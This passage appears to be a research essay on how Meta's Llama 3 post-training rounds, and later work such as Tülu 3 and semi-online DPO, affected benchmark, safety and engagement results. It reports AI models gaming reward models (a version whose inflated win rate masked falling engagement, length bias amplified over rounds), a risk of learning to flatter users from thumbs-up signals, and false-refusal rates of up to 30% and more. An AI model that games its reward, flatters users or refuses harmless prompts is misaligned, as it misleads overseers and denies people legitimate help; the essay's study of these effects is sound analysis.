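If the nine sets were equally large and each prompt was judged once, each set had about 780 prompts, and a gap of up to about 5 points could be chance. On that basis, the 405B model was roughly level with this version of GPT-4 overall. Meta describes the results against GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer model, as mixed. That seems generous, because GPT-4o was ahead in all seven rows, and only its lead on single English prompts was small enough to be chance.

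In a separate test with 2,000 prompts, annotators compared the 405B model with GPT-4o on tasks that required running code. The 405B model did significantly better on text-only tasks and on drawing plots, but worse when the user had uploaded a file.

Meta found that tone, structure and length heavily influenced annotators' choices. Post-training aims to improve these qualities, so human evaluation is a sensible way to measure it, although, as with Llama 2, a win may reflect style more than accuracy. The bigger problem for judging the rounds is that Meta compared the 405B model only with other companies' models, so the results show how the final model compared with competitors but not how much Llama 3 improved between rounds. Meta could have tracked that improvement by running the same hidden prompts on the best model from each round.

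### Benchmarks before and after post-training

On standard benchmarks, the 405B model looked somewhat stronger relative to GPT-4 than it had to human annotators:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions, such as a minimum length | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
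| MATH | Competition maths | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MGSM | School maths in several languages | 91.6 | 85.9 | 90.5 | 91.6 |

These were strong results for mid-2024. The *Llama 3.1-70B* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, ranks the 70B model 6th of 67 at its release but 180th of 247 now.

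Meta considers its human evaluations consistent with the benchmarks, but the results differ in some places. The 405B model beat GPT-4 on MGSM and on a translated test of general knowledge, but annotators clearly preferred GPT-4's responses in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. It also came within 1.2 points of GPT-4o on HumanEval, which tests writing short functions, but lost by 20 points in coding conversations, which can involve several revisions of a program.

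A comparison that does tell us something about the six rounds is between each pretrained model and the chat model Meta made from it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports both sets of scores:

| Benchmark | 8B: pretrained → chat | 70B: pretrained → chat | 405B: pretrained → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.7 → 69.4 | 79.3 → 83.6 | 85.2 → 87.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.1 → 48.3 | 53.8 → 66.4 | 61.6 → 73.3 |
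| GSM8K (school maths) | 57.2 → 84.5 | 83.7 → 95.1 | 89.0 → 96.8 |
| MATH | 20.3 → 51.9 | 41.4 → 68.0 | 53.8 → 73.8 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 → 72.6 | 58.5 → 80.5 | 61.0 → 89.0 |

The gains in maths and code are large. Part of them may come from different test conditions, because a pretrained model often needs worked examples in its prompt to produce an answer in the right form, but post-training clearly made these skills much more usable. Scores improved far less on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge from pretraining.

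This comparison covers all of post-training at once, so it doesn't show whether six rounds worked better than one large round. Most of the human comparisons were general English, while the biggest improvements came in maths and code, where Meta relied heavily on synthetic answers. This suggests that human comparisons weren't the main source of the benchmark gains. Preference training may well have contributed too, as Meta believed it had for the April models.

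Meta removed exact matches with benchmark prompts from its post-training data, but this wouldn't catch reworded questions. Both the pretrained and the chat models did substantially worse on deliberately altered maths problems than on ordinary GSM8K ones, and the pattern was similar for both. This offers some reassurance about overfitting, because the gap would probably have grown if post-training had mainly taught the models to recognise familiar GSM8K questions.

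### Violations and false refusals

For safety, Meta measured false refusals and the violation rate, which is how often a model's response to an adversarial prompt breaks the safety rules. One prompt for false refusals was a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. Meta used more than 4,000 test prompts for each capability or language across the two measures.

Meta published the overall rates as charts without exact values. It didn't name the three competitors because outsiders couldn't reproduce its internal tests. On its own, the 405B model had a significantly lower violation rate than a competing open model but a higher false refusal rate. On tasks using a search engine, it was significantly safer than one commercial system but had a slightly higher false refusal rate.

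Some of the best safety results also depended on Llama Guard 3, a separate 8B classifier that checks prompts and responses. Here is how it changed the 405B model's rates when it checked both:

| Language | Change in violations | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| English | −86% | +102% |
| French | −59% | +29% |
| German | −77% | +37% |
| Hindi | −71% | +62% |
| Thai | −51% | +39% |

These are relative changes. If the 405B model alone broke the rules on 5% of adversarial English prompts and refused 20% of harmless ones, adding the classifier would change those rates to 0.7% and about 40%. The starting rates are invented, but they show how many more harmless prompts the system could refuse in exchange for the extra protection. The improvement comes from filtering the chat model's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't measure how well the rounds trained the chat model itself.

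Meta claims that Llama 3 balances helpfulness and harmlessness much better than Llama 2 did. This is plausible, since Llama 2 often refused harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, and Meta wrote prompts of this kind and trained Llama 3 to answer them. But the safety charts don't include Llama 2. Meta mentions XSTest, the public test on which Röttger and colleagues had measured Llama 2's false refusals, but relied on its own benchmarks. Publishing XSTest scores would have made the claim much easier to check.

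### From April to July 2024

Meta released 8B and 70B chat models in both April and July, which gives a second before-and-after comparison. The April scores come from Meta's model card and the July scores from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*:

| Benchmark | 8B, April | 8B, July | 70B, April | 70B, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.4 | 69.4 | 82.0 | 83.6 |
| GSM8K | 79.6 | 84.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 |
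| MATH | 30.0 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 68.0 |
| HumanEval | 62.2 | 72.6 | 81.7 | 80.5 |
| GPQA | 34.2 | 32.8 | 39.5 | 46.7 |

The MATH scores rose most, even though each prompt for the April models included four worked examples and the prompts for the July models included none. The GPQA settings may also have differed. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 70B model's drop was only two problems. The 8B model solved 17 more.

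Epoch AI's figures also suggest an improvement, at least for the larger model. On the hardest MATH problems, the April 70B model scored 23% and the July one scored 37%. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the 70B model rose from 121 to 125. The 8B model rose only from 110 to 111, so its large gain on MATH apparently didn't extend to everything else.

Meta hasn't disclosed how many rounds the April models went through. They may have had several, so these gains don't show the effect of going from one round to six.

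Meta also changed pretraining. It extended the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. This took about 800 billion tokens of extra training for the 405B model, and Meta used a similar recipe for the smaller models. At the end of pretraining, Meta increased the share of very high-quality data.

The pretrained models' MMLU scores barely changed, from 66.6 to 66.7 for the 8B model and from 79.5 to 79.3 for the 70B, so changes in pretraining probably don't explain much of the chat models' small MMLU gains. They could explain more of the gains in maths. When Meta added the GSM8K and MATH training questions to the last stage of an 8B model's pretraining, its scores on held-out questions improved by 24.0% and 6.4% respectively. The effect on the 405B model was negligible. Meta left those training sets out of the data for its released models,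 but the experiment shows that a small change late in pretraining can have a large effect on a small model's maths.

Post-training had also changed. The July models had to handle tools, long documents and eight languages, whereas Meta had intended the April models for use in English. Meta had apparently stopped using PPO by July. It also used the much stronger 405B model to improve the July 8B and 70B models, which alone might explain a good part of their gains in maths and code.

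These changes didn't all favour the July models. Training an 8B model for more languages and longer documents may leave it less capacity for English questions, so the new post-training could have helped more than the table shows. A fair test would use the same pretrained model and mix of skills, and change only the number of rounds.

### Tests of single ingredients

Meta ran experiments on individual parts of a round but rarely published the size of the effect. None of these experiments varied the number of rounds or tested old preference comparisons against new ones.

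Rejection sampling, a central part of each round, helps with ordinary conversation but not necessarily with every skill. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that it brought no gains on Meta's benchmarks for tool use, so Meta left it out of that training. One possible reason is that tool messages are short. Thirty versions of the same search query may differ so little that choosing the best one barely helps.

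When Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 only on short examples, the model lost much of the ability to handle long documents that it had gained in pretraining. Meta found that making 0.1% of the examples synthetic long documents gave the best balance between long and short tasks. These long examples averaged about 38,100 tokens, compared with 846 across the whole dataset, so they made up roughly 5% of the tokens.

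DPO on short examples alone did not harm the model's handling of long documents, provided that the SFT model was already good at them. Meta suspected that this was because DPO involved fewer training steps. The result matters for repeated rounds because fine-tuning started from the pretrained model each time. If one round's data had left out long documents, the model could have lost the skill again, even if the previous round's model had learned it well.

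Meta also reported strong gains on MGSM, without giving a figure, from translating its existing synthetic maths problems into other languages. This required no new human comparisons.

The safety experiments suggest that data choice could matter a lot even within one round. Meta fine-tuned 8B and 70B models on different mixes of safety and helpfulness data. The models it plotted had false refusal rates of roughly 2–3%, but their violation rates ranged from roughly 20% to 60%. The 8B models needed a larger share of safety data to be as safe as the 70B models. Meta also found that the quality of the safety data mattered more than the quantity.

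Meta found that DPO safety training worked particularly well when the chosen and rejected responses were very different in meaning, as measured by a model's internal representations. This fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that DPO can make a model less safe when those representations are too similar. Meta's result also means that a new batch of comparisons could improve safety because its pairs were better chosen, even if the responses were no fresher.

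## 2024 to 2026: tests by others and Meta's change of method

Meta did not report a version of Llama 3's post-training with fewer rounds, but it released the pretrained models, so other groups could post-train them differently. Two projects did this in 2024 without the repeated human annotation that Meta used. One ran three automated rounds and the other a single pass.

### Three automated rounds on the 8B model

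Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 8B on public instruction data and then put it through three rounds of DPO. Each round had three steps:

1. The current policy wrote 8 or 16 answers (the paper gives both numbers) to each of 20,000 prompts, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7.
2. A reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.
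3. The team added the new pairs to those from earlier rounds and ran DPO on all of them, with the SFT model as the reference.

Meta restarted from the pretrained model in every round, whereas Dong and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy. Continuing halved the training time, and they saw no loss in performance.

No person judged the new answers. The team trained the reward model once, before the first round, on about 849,000 public comparisons, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had labelled roughly two-thirds of them. Meta's human feedback still influenced the reward model indirectly, because the team started from Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model.

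In the results below, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard give win rates, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10. GPT-4 models are the judges in all three. AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts for answer length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.2 | 5.6 | 7.69 | 74.2 |
| SFT, then DPO once on an existing dataset | 22.5 | 22.4 | 8.17 | 79.8 |
| SFT, then three rounds of DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 8.46 | 80.7 |
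| Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model | 22.9 | 20.6 | 8.16 | 79.6 |

Three rounds did clearly better than one DPO run in conversation, and slightly better in school maths. But the single run made one pass over a different dataset, while each of the three rounds made two passes over pairs of the policy's own answers. The gain could therefore come from better pairs or more training. The team could have isolated the effect of repetition by running one large round in which the SFT model answered all 60,000 prompts and the same reward model scored the answers.

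The choice of reward model mattered at least as much. When Dong and colleagues repeated the three rounds with another public reward model, UltraRM-13B, the policy reached only 20.7 on AlpacaEval 2, below the single DPO run. UltraRM-13B had a stronger bias toward long answers, and the policy's answers were 14% longer. Adding a length penalty to the original reward model shortened the answers by 42%, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 38.1 and lowered the Arena-Hard score to 22.1. Dong and colleagues report that repeating the cycle amplified the length bias, which makes sense if the same reward model chooses the preferred answers in every round.

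They also give a theoretical reason to work in rounds. In their analysis, one of the two policies that supply the answers should be the best guess from the data so far. The other should explore kinds of answers whose reward the data leaves most uncertain. If the true reward is a weighted sum of d features of an answer, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, the following is enough for one of the resulting policies to come within ε of the best possible one:

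rounds ≈ d

comparisons per round ≈ d / ε²

Halving the error requires four times as many comparisons in each round but no extra rounds. Nobody knows d for a real chat model, so a developer can't use the formula to choose between three rounds and six. Dong and colleagues couldn't calculate the uncertainty for a real model, so they used the best and worst answers as a practical substitute. They interpret Llama 2's varied temperatures as another way to explore.

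### One pass with Tülu 3

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained the pretrained Llama 3.1 models with SFT, DPO and a stage they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For DPO, they compared their SFT model's answers with those of other language models. In the last stage, the policy earned a reward only when its answer passed a correctness check, for example on a maths problem or an instruction with precise requirements. Lambert's course slides for RLHF Book, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, call this "simple three-stage post-training" and Llama 3's six rounds a complex multi-stage recipe.

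The simpler recipe slightly outscored Meta's chat models on average. The averages cover 12 benchmarks for the two smaller models and 10 for the largest:

| Size | Meta's average | Tülu 3's average | Tülu 3's lead | Lead without AlpacaEval 2 and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 62.9 | 65.1 | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| 70B | 74.1 | 76.2 | +2.1 | −0.3 |
| 405B | 79.0 | 80.7 | +1.7 | +0.5 |

Most of Tülu 3's lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, where it was 10 to 16 points ahead, and, for the two smaller models, from safety tests. The two recipes were about equal on the remaining tests.

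Lambert and colleagues also published the 405B model's scores after each stage. Its average was 77.5 after SFT, 79.6 after DPO and 80.7 after the final stage, reinforcement learning. SFT alone brought it within 1.5 points of Meta's finished model. DPO lowered its MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.3. For maths, checking answers reliably apparently helped more than adding preference data.

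These results are good evidence that a developer can match Meta's scores on standard benchmarks without six rounds of human comparisons, but much weaker evidence that Meta's rounds were unnecessary. Lambert and colleagues had used every benchmark in the table to guide development, although they kept other tests aside. Tülu 3 also came out four months after Llama 3.1 and was trained partly on other models' answers, and some of those models had probably gone through many rounds of human feedback. Meta's annotators mostly judged general English conversations of about four turns. AlpacaEval 2 is the closest benchmark to this work, but its conversations have only one turn and its judge is GPT-4.

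### Practical reasons for rounds

In Interconnects, Lambert says that rounds mostly suit vendors' deliveries and reduce risk. This doesn't settle how many rounds a developer needs. He counts six for Llama 3.1 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron, which also had two rounds of SFT, and says that nobody outside these companies knows whether there is a ceiling. He describes each new generation as letting the model get slightly better, and he expects automated online training to replace the manual rounds eventually.

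This explanation and the staleness of old comparisons can both be true, but they lead to different predictions about a team that receives all its comparisons at the start. The team would lose little if rounds mainly suit vendors and cautious managers, but it would fall behind, even with the same number of comparisons, if old answers are a poor guide to a new policy.

Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic measurement as evidence of how far a policy moves. By late in training, the policy was on average more than e^25 (about 72 billion) times as likely to write its own responses as the initial model was to write them. Over a 250-token response, a ratio of e^25 requires only an 11% rise in the probability of each token. The measurement shows that the policy moved, but not how much worse the old comparisons became as training data.

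### Llama 4 and continuous filtering

For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta replaced the loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO. *The Llama 4 Herd* describes light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers as it trains, and finally light DPO to fix remaining problems with response quality. Meta had found that SFT and DPO could constrain the model too much, so that it explored less during reinforcement learning and became less accurate, particularly in reasoning, coding and maths. For its largest model, the two-trillion-parameter Behemoth, Meta discarded 95% of the SFT data.

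Meta made the prompts for Llama 2 and Llama 3 harder between rounds. With Llama 4, it adjusted the difficulty during training by alternating between updating the model and using it to filter the prompts, keeping only the medium and hard ones. For Behemoth, it also dropped prompts with zero "advantage", meaning that all answers to the prompt earned the same reward.

Suppose the policy generates eight answers to a maths problem and each correct answer earns the same reward. If it solves the problem 95% of the time, all eight answers will be correct in 66% of cases, and comparing them provides no training signal. If it solves the problem half the time, all eight will be right or all wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. A prompt can therefore become nearly useless as the policy improves, and a developer who changes prompts only between rounds will keep generating answers to it until the round ends.

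Meta credits the harder prompts with a "step change in performance", but *The Llama 4 Herd* does not compare scores with and without them. The post also does not describe any rounds of human comparisons. Because it is a product announcement, Meta may have collected such comparisons without mentioning them.

### How fresh the answers need to be

Meta researchers ran a controlled test of fresh answers in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained the 8B Llama 3.1 chat model with DPO and varied how often the copy that wrote the answers received the latest weights. The starting model wrote every answer in the offline version, while the online version updated the copy after every training step. Semi-online versions updated it less often.

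They also tested GRPO, an online algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. A program checked the maths answers, and a public reward model scored the chat answers, so the experiment needed no new human labels.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
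| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9 | Too unstable | Too unstable |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | Not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, new weights every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Refreshing the answers helped on all three tests. On Math500, refreshing them every 100 steps worked about as well as doing so after every step, and the small differences could be due to chance. This is much better evidence for fresh answers than the comparison by Dong and colleagues, because the starting model, the prompts and the source of the rewards stayed the same within each task. Vendors' delivery schedules can't explain the result.

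The chat runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, so refreshing every 10 steps produced as many as 150 sets of new answers, far more than Llama 3's six rounds. The experiment shows that answering all the prompts once, before training, is not enough and that refreshing at every step may be unnecessary. It doesn't show whether six rounds would give most of the benefit.

The reward model also stayed fixed, so the test did not measure the value of updating it. Some of the chat gains may have come from exploiting the reward model, since it favoured length and the policy's answers grew longer. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to limit this by using a length-adjusted reward to choose among saved versions of the policy.

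Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding a likelihood term for the chosen response, as Meta had done in Llama 3's DPO loss. This didn't help in online or semi-online maths training, where the chosen answers had not become much less likely anyway. Llama 3 may have needed the term partly because its preference pairs came from other models, but they didn't test that.

Training only on chat reduced the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on maths and then on chat gave a score of 33.3, while training on both together gave 57.3. A round devoted to one skill could therefore undo much of the gains from an earlier round, which supports Llama 3's practice of putting data for many skills into the same loop.

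### Fifteen versions of a chat product

Meta's most detailed account of repeated cycles covers the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe fifteen versions of the underlying model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. For each version, the team collected conversations with recent models, had annotators compare responses, and retrained the reward models on the growing pool of comparisons. It then trained a new chat model from Llama 3.1 70B with SFT, a little DPO and online reinforcement learning.

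The team wanted to increase engagement, which is a different goal from helpfulness because a more engaging character isn't necessarily better for the person talking to it. It measured "breadth", or how regularly people used the characters, and "depth", or how much they used them if they used them at all.

Before the launch, people compared each version with the previous one. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 papers did not report results of this kind. People preferred the newer version in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, whereas the reward model's estimates ranged from 53.6% to 57.6%. The small gains apparently added up, since the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7.

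After the launch, the team gave randomly chosen users either a new version or the current one for a week. Seven of the eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the increase came from image features rather than better training. Letting users ask for images added 1.7% to breadth in version 9, and letting the model decide when to create one contributed to a further 2.1% in version 10.

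Version 12 was the exception. Its reward-model win rate over the previous version rose to 70.7% on user conversations but was only 43.7% on internal ones, and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Touvron and colleagues had suggested that regular updates helped protect Llama 2 from reward hacking, but here reward hacking occurred despite them. The team afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

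This failure also supports Lambert's point about risk, because the team noticed the problem after one version and corrected it in the next. Similarly, false refusals on internal conversations rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6 and later settled at around 20%.

### How quickly the reward models aged

Nie and colleagues measured what the Llama 2 paper left out, the accuracy that an old reward model loses on newer responses. They trained four reward models in late 2024, each on all the comparisons up to a certain date, and tested them on batches from before and after that date. These are the accuracies when annotators judged responses in existing conversations:

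| Latest training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did much worse on the next batch than on the latest one in its training data. When annotators held the conversations themselves, accuracy on the next batch was 50% to 55%, barely better than guessing. In the December column, adding the October and November data raised accuracy by 4.4 points, and adding December's own data raised it by another 12.3 points. The quantity of data, rather than its freshness, could explain this difference only if the December batch was far larger than the others.

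The policy's changes may not explain the whole drop, because pairs in the same batch can also share popular characters, product features and annotators, all of which can change by the next batch. The drop is still strong evidence that a reward model in a live product needs regular updates. Keeping the older comparisons did no visible harm, since the December model remained accurate on every earlier batch.

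In another experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on the pairs where all three agreed, but accuracy stayed at 59.0% when measured against labels from one randomly chosen annotator. Llama 2's reward models may therefore have improved more between batches than their modest accuracy figures showed.

### Fresh conversations and old habits

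Nie and colleagues also tested the effect of the prompts' age. They trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on newer conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. Both models wrote new responses during training, so the benefit came from the conversations they were continuing. This is another reason to train in rounds, because much of the prompt in a long chat consists of the model's own earlier replies.

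The policy can also learn bad habits from fresh conversations. In one test, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so it couldn't reward them directly. The policy's average use of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per response over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier turns. The team therefore began cleaning the conversations as well as correcting the reward model.

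Nie and colleagues' work also weakens the case that falling reward scores showed Llama 2's prompts becoming harder. They found that low average scores were an unreliable measure of difficulty, partly because longer conversations scored systematically lower. Llama 2's examples had also grown longer. When Nie and colleagues selected prompts with low average scores, they got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. They switched to prompts on which the scores varied widely between responses.

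Meta got feedback from live users that Llama 2's annotators couldn't provide, but it was hard to train on. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or saying good night, so a model trained to earn more thumbs-ups could learn to flatter. The team predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but used these predictions only to help choose answers in rejection sampling. Annotators' comparisons remained the main source of the reward.

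The team first used online DPO for reinforcement learning, then switched to GRPO after it produced 1.52% more engagement breadth in a test. Lanchantin and colleagues had found the two about equally good. Nie and colleagues write that other design choices can matter more than the algorithm.

The focus on engagement hurt performance in math and programming. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH and 66.6% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, while Meta's general 70B chat model scored 68.0% and 86.0%.
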